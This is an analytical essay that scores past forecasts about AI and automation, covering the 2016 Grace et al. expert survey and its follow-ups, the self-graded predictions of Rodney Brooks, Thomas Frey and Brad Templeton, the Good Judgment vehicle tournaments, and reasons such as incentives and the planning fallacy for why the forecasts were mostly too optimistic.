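Most of the predictions in the last five sections had a date but no probability. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues collected forecasts with both from AI researchers. They contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* presents the results, which include the cautious replies as well as the bold ones, unlike a collection of quotations.

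About four in five respondents worked in academia. The researchers who did not reply had more citations on average than those who did (4,528 compared with 2,741) and about two and a half more years in the field. This could have skewed the results, but among those who replied, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected human-level AI.

Forecasts differed more by where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia thought machines would be able to replace retail salespeople in 10 years, while those with a first degree from North America said 20. The figures for surgeons were 31 and 41 years. The two groups nearly agreed about truck drivers, at a little over 10 years.

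### What "feasible" meant

Each respondent received four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32 that included folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at poker. A task counted as feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year, even if none would choose to.

Some respondents also answered questions about whole occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. An occupation counted as automatable when unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". This test is harder than the one for tasks, which only had to be feasible. A robot that folds shirts would meet that standard even if a laboratory spent millions of dollars on it.

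Neither test requires anyone to use the machine, so the survey's dates are predictions of when machines will be able to do the work. A bank might keep its telephone staff because customers like them, even if a machine could do the job just as well.

Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reached 50%. These were the main ones:

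- 2024: translating about as well as a fluent amateur
- 2026: writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade
- 2027: driving a truck
- 2031: working as a retail salesperson
- 2049: writing a *New York Times* bestseller
- 2053: working as a surgeon

A date of this kind isn't a promise. If the researchers were perfectly calibrated, about half of the events would come after their dates.

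### The first check, in 2023

Levermore scored the 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year, so he used the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 of the tasks had been publicly achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers had expected about 9.

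The total could have been right by luck, if errors in both directions cancelled out. Readers can check this in the table Levermore published of the individual forecasts and his verdicts.

| Chance the researchers gave | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

This is decent calibration for such a small sample. The only task in the highest-confidence row was winning the World Series of Poker.

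Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.19 in one version of his article and 0.21 in another. The difference matters because the score needs a baseline. Someone who gave every task a 10 in 32 chance would have scored about 0.215:

(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.215

A score of 0.19 is about 12% better than the constant guess. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the respondents had been asked about, so a task with a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10 counted as 10%. Applying his rule to the published table, however, gives 0.2125, which is only 1% better than the constant guess.

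Levermore's rounding seems to have made little difference to the score, though he thought it penalised the researchers unfairly. Drawing a straight line between each pair of points, instead of rounding down, gives a score of 0.216.

The constant guess has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 2016 could have known that the right number was 10. The researchers also knew something about which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly reassigned their dates among the tasks, he got a much worse score, 0.31. That shuffle was worse than average, but the average over all possible shuffles of his table is about 0.27, still clearly worse than the researchers' 0.21.

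He also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, by moving all their dates.

| Change to the time until every date | Score in the 0.19 version | Score in the 0.21 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Every change made the score worse, so the researchers had no large overall bias in either direction. But the table probably exaggerates how precise they were. Of the seven tasks they gave a 50% to 89% chance, five had a 50% date 5 or 5.5 years away. A 20% delay pushes all five past Levermore's cut-off, and his rounding then lowers their chances from 50% to 10%.

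Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given low odds to writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions, which he marked as achieved. They had given at least even odds to folding laundry and to beating the best players of Angry Birds and the strategy game StarCraft, which he marked as not achieved. Some of his verdicts are debatable, as he acknowledged. For example, he marked writing a school essay as not achieved, although ChatGPT had been released three months earlier.

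### Two wordings, two forecasts

Grace's team asked about every task in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should agree, because both describe the same beliefs.

Forecasts in the survey often differed depending on whether the question asked for a date or a probability. When asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, the median respondent said 10. When asked for the chance of this within 10 years, the median respondent said 27.5%.

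Only 38 people answered the song question, about 19 for each wording, so some of the gap could be chance. The full results, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), allow a better test. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was exactly 10 years. If the wording made no difference, people asked for the chance within 10 years should have answered 50% for those tasks. They gave less than 50% for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three, with an average of 42%. AI Impacts described the effect as consistent, but it was reversed for three of these tasks, and Levermore also found some reversals in a check of ten tasks.

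Respondents gave a 60% chance that within 10 years AI could produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new Taylor Swift song, but less than half that chance that it could produce a Top 40 song. This is also odd, because new Taylor Swift songs usually reach the Top 40, so the chance of a Top 40 song should have been at least about as high.

The effect was much larger for the most general questions. On average, respondents thought it would take 45 years for machines to have an even chance of beating people at every task, but 122 years to have an even chance of being able to do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they beat people at every task. Among respondents asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

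Nobody knew in 2016 which wording of the question gave more accurate forecasts, so Grace's team averaged the two. For 2026, the ten-year chances that respondents gave directly add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks, but the chances implied by their dates, using straight lines between the points, add up to between 18 and 19.

### The ten-year questions

The ten-year questions came due in mid-2026. The table below scores the ten closest to writing, driving and physical work. The verdicts are this report's judgements. A strict "yes" requires a public demonstration of the ability. A generous "yes" also covers something that a leading laboratory could probably do within a year, or a narrower version of a job.

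| Ability | Chance by 2026, asked directly | Chance implied by dates | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 50% | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Write a high-grade school essay | 25% | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 27.5% | 50% | No | Yes |
| Write a bestseller | 1% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 55% | 90% | No | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 50% | No | No |
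| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km, on two legs | 30% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Work as a truck driver | 50% | 50% | No | Yes |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 30% | 34% | No | No |
| Work as a surgeon | 5% | 10% | No | No |

The first two forecasts have come true. Chatbots now translate most widely spoken languages at least as well as a fluent amateur. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, so the essay forecast came true about three years early. The question also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, but these look for copied text, and chatbots rarely copy whole passages.

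The song and the bestseller are harder to score. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song topped a Billboard chart for paid downloads, but a song can lead that chart with only a few thousand sales. No openly AI-written novel seems to have become a *New York Times* bestseller. The case for a generous score is that readers often prefer short passages by fine-tuned models to passages by trained writers, and that books critics dislike can still make the list. But nobody has shown that readers feel the same way about a whole AI novel, so the bestseller is the least certain "yes" in the table.

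Robots can fold clothes, but none seems to have publicly matched a shop worker's speed on ordinary garments. A generous judge could think a well-funded laboratory was within a year of doing so. The LEGO task is much harder than it sounds because a robot with general-purpose hardware has to assemble any set, including those with thousands of small pieces.

The surprising result was in running. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, also faster than any person has run the distance on a road, so we can conclude that winning the shorter race was feasible even without a staged race.

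Driverless trucks carry freight on a few routes, mostly in Texas. A generous scorer could count that as a "yes", but the trucks are far from doing a driver's whole job. A chatbot can recommend a pair of shoes but can't fetch the right size from the stockroom. Surgical robots have performed parts of operations on animals, which is far from replacing a surgeon.

| Forecast | Expected "yes" | Strict count | Strict Brier score | Generous count | Generous Brier score |
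|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance asked directly | 3.3 | 3 | 0.24 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Chance implied by dates | 4.7 | 3 | 0.22 | 7 | 0.22 |

On a strict reading, respondents who gave probabilities directly were about right on how many abilities would arrive but poor at picking which ones. On a generous reading, they were far too pessimistic. Respondents who gave dates scored better on both readings. This is slight evidence that people forecast AI more accurately when asked for dates, but it depends on ten questions and some arguable verdicts. Changing the verdict on the bestseller would move the score for respondents who gave probabilities by almost 0.10.

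The survey's largest miss is not among these ten questions. Respondents gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, within 10 years. The published date was about 2050, but AI systems have already solved entire Putnam papers. Respondents also gave a 5% chance that AI could routinely and autonomously produce theorems for top journals, with a date of about 2059. AI has since solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People still choose many of the problems, so it is arguable whether AI does this autonomously, but 5% looks much too low.

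### How later surveys moved the dates

A second survey, in late 2019, included some of the 2016 respondents and some new ones. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported that respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The new respondents' expectations about advanced AI were similar to those of the 2016 respondents, and the predicted dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

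Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the broadest forecasts from all three rounds.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance machines can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
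| 10% chance machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Grace's team added four publication venues in 2023 but found that researchers from the new and old venues held similar opinions, so the shift did not simply come from surveying a more excitable group.

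The narrower forecasts, for individual tasks and occupations, moved differently. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and find that the dates for 15 moved later and three moved earlier. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. But between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, with an average shift of one year earlier across all 32.

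The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about some of the 15 tasks whose dates moved later, but not necessarily all of them. Their date for folding laundry was 2022, and it had to move because no robot was fast enough by then. But the later surveys also included tasks that AI had arguably already achieved, and respondents could only say how many years away a task was, not that it had become feasible two years earlier. A forecast that had come true early could therefore still receive a new date in the future and count as having moved later.

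The chances for whole occupations don't have this problem, since no machine had replaced any of them. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 95% chance that truck driving would be automatable within 50 years, and 91.5% for retail sales. By 2022 these had fallen to about 90% and 80%, while surgery stayed at about 50%, according to HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). HolonIQ describes the surgery figure as the share of surgeons' roles that would be automated, but respondents were giving a probability. The small drop for truck driving came after six years in which driverless vehicles repeatedly missed their expected dates.

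The wording effect also persisted in the larger surveys. In 2023, respondents who were asked for dates estimated that machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task in 17 years, while the estimate from those asked for probabilities was 34 years. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

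Even after their forecasts shifted sharply in 2023, the researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They expected AI to take 22 years to produce theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. If the September 2026 solution to a Millennium Prize problem stands, the second forecast was about 24 years too late.

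## Forecasters who kept score, and a forecasting tournament

The researchers in the 2016 survey gave their forecasts once and left the scoring to others. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Thomas Frey published lists of dated predictions and later graded themselves. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car team, named a single day in his forecast. Almost 3,000 other people entered two forecasting tournaments about the future of vehicles, and the organisers judged the answer to every question.

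### Brooks's three kinds of date

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has demonstrated it. His predictions covered cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He dated them "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

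A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to satisfy. "No earlier than 2028" comes true if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. It fails only if the forecaster was too pessimistic, and picking an earlier date reduces that risk. A "by" forecast fails only if the forecaster was too optimistic. Someone who gives both dates can be wrong in either direction.

Brooks rarely gave both an earliest and a latest date. His table on cars has 18 predictions, of which 15 carry a "no earlier than" date and three are "not in my lifetime". Only one also has a "by" date, so the table could rarely show that he was too optimistic. In that one, Brooks predicted that by 2031 some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area to make room for driverless cars. He now thinks the prediction is "in grave danger".

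Brooks acknowledged this weakness in an early scorecard, where he said he might use a special colour for "no earlier than" dates that he had marked correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later. His dates were bolder in 2018 than they look now, because carmakers were then promising the same things for 2020 and 2021.

### Taxis in 10 cities, in 50, and to any address

Brooks expected driverless taxis to start with marked stops, like buses. He predicted these would reach 10 major US cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He expected a service that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within a limited part of one city, no earlier than 2032.

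The 10-city forecast was very good. Waymo passed ten cities during 2026, so a slightly more cautious forecaster would have been wrong. The event as Brooks literally defined it still hasn't happened, because he also specified that people would drive the same cars at other times. He now considers that unlikely before 2050 and says he "got suckered" by Elon Musk's hype.

In mid-2026, Brooks marked the 50-city forecast correct 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in 2027 to reach 50. His estimate for 2026 was out of date within weeks. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city this month* (Popa, 2026) describes the opening that brought the total to 15. Waymo would now have to slightly more than triple to reach 50, and it had just roughly tripled. Brooks will probably still be right, since 35 new cities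 in a year is far more than the ten Waymo had just added, but he closed the question too early.

City counts also depend on which date is treated as the start of service. Waymo began admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, as Compton reported, but opened the service to everyone with the app only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The forecast about arbitrary stops went badly. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He didn't count it as meeting the forecast, mainly because remote staff help the cars. Brooks (2025) also complained that Waymo sometimes dropped him half a block from home in the rain and wouldn't let him change the spot.

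Brooks seems to have had the order backwards. His dates suggest that taxis with fixed stops would spread to 50 cities before any taxi could stop wherever its passenger liked, but Waymo's taxis could do something close to that before the company had reached ten cities. Brooks underestimated what the cars could do, but was about right about how fast a company could expand to new cities.

### Whether remote help disqualifies a robotaxi

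The best argument for Brooks's rule is that it matches what people meant in 2018 by a self-driving car, which was one that would reach its destination without any human control inputs. Companies raised money on that understanding. If a company can redefine its product after missing a deadline, it can claim to have kept almost any promise. The staff also reduce the saving from having no driver. Brooks applies the same strict rule to the executives he criticises, so he isn't simply favouring himself.

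But Brooks didn't mention remote help in his prediction. He specified a driverless taxi service with arbitrary stops, and commented beside it in 2018 that Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis could already do this. Anyone who had bet against him could reasonably have asked for the money in 2024. Brooks himself says the remote helpers give advice that overrides some of the car's decisions, but don't steer or brake. In January 2025, when the service already existed, he introduced a new grade for such cases, "hemming and hawing". A commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion, called this "rules lawyering".

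How often the cars need help should also matter. In 2025 Brooks cited reports of one intervention every mile or two, but California's figures for summer 2026 suggest the cars need help far less often.

The critics have the better case on this prediction, because it describes a service and the service exists. Brooks's objection is stronger against forecasts that robotaxis would be cheap. He has also been inconsistent. In his mid-2026 revision, he allowed remote help for the 50-city forecast, though still no safety drivers in the front seats. This made the forecast harder for him to get right, which is to his credit, but he still expected to get it right. If he had also allowed remote help for the forecast about arbitrary stops, it would have changed from a disputed success to an eight-year miss.

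### Flying cars and the "next big thing"

Brooks predicted that no flying car would be on sale to any American with enough money before 2036, and that there would be no more than about 26,000 of them, or 0.01% of US cars, before 2042. He meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. The term has since come to mean eVTOLs, which usually can't drive on roads and haven't yet entered ordinary taxi service. In March 2026 the head of one company told Brooks that it had sold six single-seaters at $4 million each. A strict reading, which excludes these sales, is fair here because rich people could already buy a helicopter in 2018, so the prediction can't have been about aircraft that don't drive. A very lenient judge could count the sales as flying cars arriving ten years early.

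Brooks's most interesting forecast about AI was that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He also said that someone had already written the key paper. He counts large language models as fulfilling the forecast, since people widely accepted them as the next big thing in 2023. The paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

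The phrase "beyond deep learning" is a problem because language models are deep learning. Brooks himself explains that they are built from the same kind of networks with many more layers. He reads this prediction generously and the one about taxis strictly, and both readings favor him. I don't think this shows bad faith, since most people grading their own work would do the same, but it is a reason to want another judge.

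Another prediction came closer to describing chatbots: a conversational program that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable patterns. The dates given were no earlier than 2023 for a laboratory version and 2025 for a deployed one. Chatbots could keep long-term context by then, but they still had habits of style that other programs could recognise.

### "A little too optimistic"

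In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had mostly predicted when things would not happen, so he means that many of them are still nowhere near happening. He said electric cars would make up 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He said a robot that could help elderly people wash and get out of bed would come no earlier than 2028, and nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks. Both forecasts are correct under his rules, but anyone who used them to plan would have prepared far too early.

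Brooks dropped the long tables in the revision he posted around late July 2026. He settled seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time, leaving 19 open and none due before 2030. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" forecasts, and he marked all six correct. The seventh, a "by" forecast that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, failed. Seven cases prove little, but we would expect this pattern if "no earlier than" forecasts are much easier to get right than "by" forecasts.

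He will also track five new predictions for the decade to 2036, which are looser than the old ones. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and two honest judges could easily disagree about whether it came true.

### Frey's 72 predictions

In August 2016 Frey listed 72 things that did not yet exist but that he predicted would be common in ten years. He graded the list in 2026 and concluded he had been too optimistic about driverless cars and too conservative about AI. His review covers about 40 of the items and gives no total score, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

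He scores his predictions about driverless cars fairly. He had predicted apps for hailing them, large fleets, and cars fitted out for work and entertainment, and he gives himself partial credit because these exist but aren't common. He is more generous to himself about crash-proof cars, which he had expected because Volvo had promised them for 2020. He says this "was not met" but still counts it as a partial hit.

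Frey counts most of his drone predictions as successes, including drones that launch fireworks, scare birds and monitor livestock. He gives no figures on how common any of these is. His prediction of drone racing through video goggles is a weaker success, because Dubai had already held a race with a million-dollar prize fund in March 2016, five months before he published the list. He marks personal travel by drone as a miss.

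The AI items show most clearly the danger of grading one's own predictions. Frey had predicted that AI would write best-selling books and legal documents and choose people's films and music. He now says all of this is real, citing Netflix recommendations, Spotify playlists and AI-drafted contracts. None of those is a book, and AI still doesn't seem to have openly written a bestseller. Netflix and Spotify were already making recommendations in 2016, so the film and music prediction fails his own condition that the thing predicted should not yet exist. His admission that he missed programs that write code, generate photorealistic images and hold long conversations is more convincing, because it counts against him.

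### Templeton's joke about London

At a *Wired* event in London in 2013, someone asked Templeton when robotaxis would arrive there, and he answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he says the exact day was a joke but was based on his real predictions at the time. He calls the result "impossibly spot on", because three companies were waiting for regulators' permission as the day approached.

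London's robotaxi service had not arrived by 8 June, when Uber still expected permission "in the coming months", according to Geo News' *London's first robotaxis 'expected in months'* (2026). Two days after Templeton's date, eNCA's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026) reported that rides would begin that summer with human operators on board. Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service at the start of September, and a photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over.

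Popa reported that no company had permission to sell driverless rides in London by mid-September. One agency must list the vehicle as safe to drive itself there, another must issue a passenger permit, and Transport for London must consent. None of these steps had happened by late August. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in September.

Templeton was therefore about ten weeks early if a taxi with a safety driver counts, and early by an unknown amount if it doesn't. That is still remarkable for a forecast made 13 years ahead, and much better than executives did in 2016 when predicting only five years ahead. But it is one forecast, made as a joke, and he retold it because it came close.

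### The vehicle tournaments

Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, ran two public tournaments with the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The first ran from April to December 2016, with 1,530 forecasters and 13 questions. Four questions were about autonomous vehicles, and three of those turned out in favour of progress. The second ran from July 2017 to August 2018, with nearly 1,600 forecasters and 17 questions. Eight of these were about autonomous vehicles, and Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report their results in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*. People could revise their forecasts until a question closed, so the table gives the crowd's forecasts from the early weeks.

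| Question | Forecasters | Crowd's early view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade secrets case by July 2018? | 309 | 75% yes | Yes |
| Will the US president sign a law exempting more driverless cars from safety rules by January 2018? | 226 | 30% yes | No |
| How many times will developers have copied Baidu's driving software on GitHub by 30 March 2018? | 241 | Split between three ranges | 2,001 to 3,000 |
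| Will Waymo open a driverless service by July 2018? | 370 | 75% yes | Yes |
| Will GM test a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018? | 409 | 70% yes | No |
| How many autonomous-vehicle crashes will be reported in California from January to June 2018? | 496 | Fewer than 10 (up to 90%) | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car with Traffic Jam Pilot, which drives itself in slow traffic, by 20 July 2018? | 312 | Near 0% yes | No |
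| How many companies will have Californian permits for driverless testing on 1 July 2018? | 154 | One to three (70%) | None |

The crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions, but on five of the eight the progress didn't happen. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that forecasters did quite well overall, but much of that came from revising late. Across all 17 questions, the crowd favoured the right answer from the start on five, switched to it later on ten, and was still wrong at the end on two. Late revisions are often easy to make. For example, if GM hasn't begun testing in New York by the last week of March, anyone can see that it will probably miss a 1 April deadline.

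The early views can be given a rough Brier score. Six of the questions were yes-or-no or can be treated that way, if the permit question becomes whether any company would have one. The crowd put about 15% on none, which implies 85% for at least one:

(0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.49 + 0 + 0.72) / 6 ≈ 0.24

That is hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Without the permit question it would be 0.14, so six questions are too few to tell how good the crowd was.

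Some individuals were clearly better than others. The top-ranked forecaster scored 0.165 over 16 questions, including those on electric cars, against a median of 0.401. Good Judgment uses Brier's original scale, so these scores are roughly 0.08 and 0.20 on the modern one. Three of the top ten had also made the top ten in 2016, although only 143 people entered both tournaments. Luck alone would almost never produce that much overlap, but answering many questions also improves a forecaster's rank.

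### When was Waymo's service "driverless"?

The crowd did worst on the Waymo question. Its estimate fell from 75% in November 2017 to 15% by early 2018 and stayed there until the organisers settled the question as "yes" on 13 March.

The rules were generous enough to count a service limited to members of Waymo's early rider programme, or one with a safety operator in the car, as long as that person wasn't in the driver's seat. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020. Someone who took "a driverless transportation service open to the public" in its plain meaning and gave it 15% was right to be doubtful, but had a squared error of 0.72. If the organisers had read the phrase the same way, the error would have been 0.02.

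Kapoor and colleagues say that almost everyone was more than 80% sure of either "yes" or "no". They attribute the doubts to legal liability, uncertainty and public mistrust. Some of the disagreement may also have been about what would count. The tournament had the same problem as Brooks, despite its written rules, a neutral judge and a gap of only a few months between the question and the answer.

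### From one year to ten

The tournaments can't show whether anyone is good at ten-year forecasts, because nobody asked the entrants in 2016 what would happen by 2026. The best entrants may have won by following the news closely and revising their forecasts quickly, which helps much less when the answer depends on events a decade away.

These forecasts do show that company plans and pending approvals can be weak evidence. Forecasters gave GM a 70% chance of testing in New York by a deadline less than five months away because the company seemed strongly committed. They expected driverless permits in California within about ten weeks because two applications were under review. People making ten-year forecasts relied on the same sort of evidence. A company's plan should count for very little over ten years if it is a poor guide to the next five months.

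Short-term questions also miss the effects of new inventions. The organisers asked about products, lawsuits and permits that people already knew were coming. The transformer paper appeared a month before the second tournament opened, but the answer to a question about its effects by August 2018 would have given almost no hint of ChatGPT. Over ten years, such inventions can matter more than anything the organisers asked about, as Frey found.

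### Verdicts

A "no earlier than" forecast counts as met on time if the event happened in or after the given year. It counts as not yet due if the event hasn't happened and that year is still ahead. Frey's items are scored on whether they were common by August 2026.

| Who | When | What | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Templeton | 2013 | Robotaxis in London | 22 June 2026 | Met in a narrower form (with a driver on board) | About 0.2 late |
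| Thomas Frey | 2016 | Driverless taxis and fleets | August 2026 | Met in a narrower form (some cities) | On time |
| Thomas Frey | 2016 | Personal travel by drone | August 2026 | Not met | Less than 1 so far |
| Thomas Frey | 2016 | Best-selling books written by AI | August 2026 | Not met | Less than 1 so far |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Met on time (ignoring use with drivers) | – |
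| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Not yet due | – |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in one major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Came early (with remote help) | About 8 early |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | Flying car on sale to any American who can afford it | No earlier than 2036 | Not yet due | – |
| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | "Next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Met in a narrower form (language models are deep learning) | On time |

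## Why the predictions erred, and in which direction

The tables for driving, air taxis, drugs, surgery and screenwriting contain 34 predictions, two of which are not yet due. None of the other 32 came true on time as stated, and nearly all the errors were optimistic. Two predictions came true late, 12 came true only in a narrower form, and 18 have not come true on any fair reading.

There are six common explanations:

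- Speakers gained from giving early dates.
- People took demonstrations for products.
- Physical tasks are harder for machines than digital ones.
- Regulators and buyers need proof of safety.
- Professions and institutions have to consent.
- Loose wording hid what speakers had promised.

To explain a forecasting error, we need to know both what caused the delay and why so many forecasters did not allow for it. Drug trials take years, for example, but a forecaster who allows for them can still give the right date.

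### Sellers and bystanders

If incentives explain the errors, people with nothing to promote should err less. In the five tables, 17 of the 27 predictions by people promoting a product or project have failed, compared with one of the five by other people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The comparison is also unfair, because three of the five came from sceptics who set no deadline.

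Elon Musk's forecasts were much too optimistic about the cars he was selling, but his doubts about other people's flying cars have so far been right.

But many people with no product to sell were too optimistic as well. American surgeons expected robots to take part in more operations by 2021 than robots did even in 2025. Entrants in the 2017 vehicle tournament were at first too optimistic on most of the questions about driverless cars.

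Magazine editors did badly too. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. He found market sizes for 33, mostly for 2015. Of these, four had annual sales above $10 billion and 14 had sales below $100 million. The magazine had missed eight other technologies that passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing. Sales are a harsh test for a young technology. The editors had consulted university researchers, who benefit when their field gets attention, but the editors themselves would have gained little from picking technologies that failed.

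A more recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025 by a small research group with no AI product to sell. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Sellers also differed a lot. Toyota promised much less than Nissan for the same year, and the prototype that Airbus hoped to fly in 2017 flew only a month late. Incentives probably push predicted dates earlier, but they can't be the whole explanation.

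### Earlier predictions about AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. This seemed to support the familiar claim that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in about 20 years. The paper also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the conclusion about experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so their paper can't show that expertise is useless.

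Past forecasts also varied more than the saying suggests. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers then became cautious. Even in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

Some early optimists had little to gain financially from their predictions. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start rapidly improving themselves in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted wait had grown to 24 years.

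### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when similar projects have overrun. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in 1994 by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their average estimate for how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as possible, 49 days, was too short.

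The students weren't trying to attract investors, so people can make this error without any incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters overlook delays they know about partly because they imagine the steps of their own plan and give too little weight to how long such plans usually take.

Kahneman's remedy was to start from the record of similar projects. In the 1970s he was on a team writing a textbook for Israeli schools, and its members expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had done, the expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert already knew this when he guessed about two years for their own book, which took eight.

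This method would have greatly improved the drug forecasts. The usual development time alone rules out Microsoft's plan to "solve" cancer by 2026, at least with new drugs. The method would have helped less with air taxis, because even the slow end of Uber's certification estimate pointed to 2024, and no eVTOL has a US certificate yet.

The main weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the similar projects. In 2016, for example, a forecaster could have compared driverless cars with smartphones, which spread within a decade, or with new kinds of aircraft, which can take 20 years to certify.

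### Demonstrations and Brooks's four time scales

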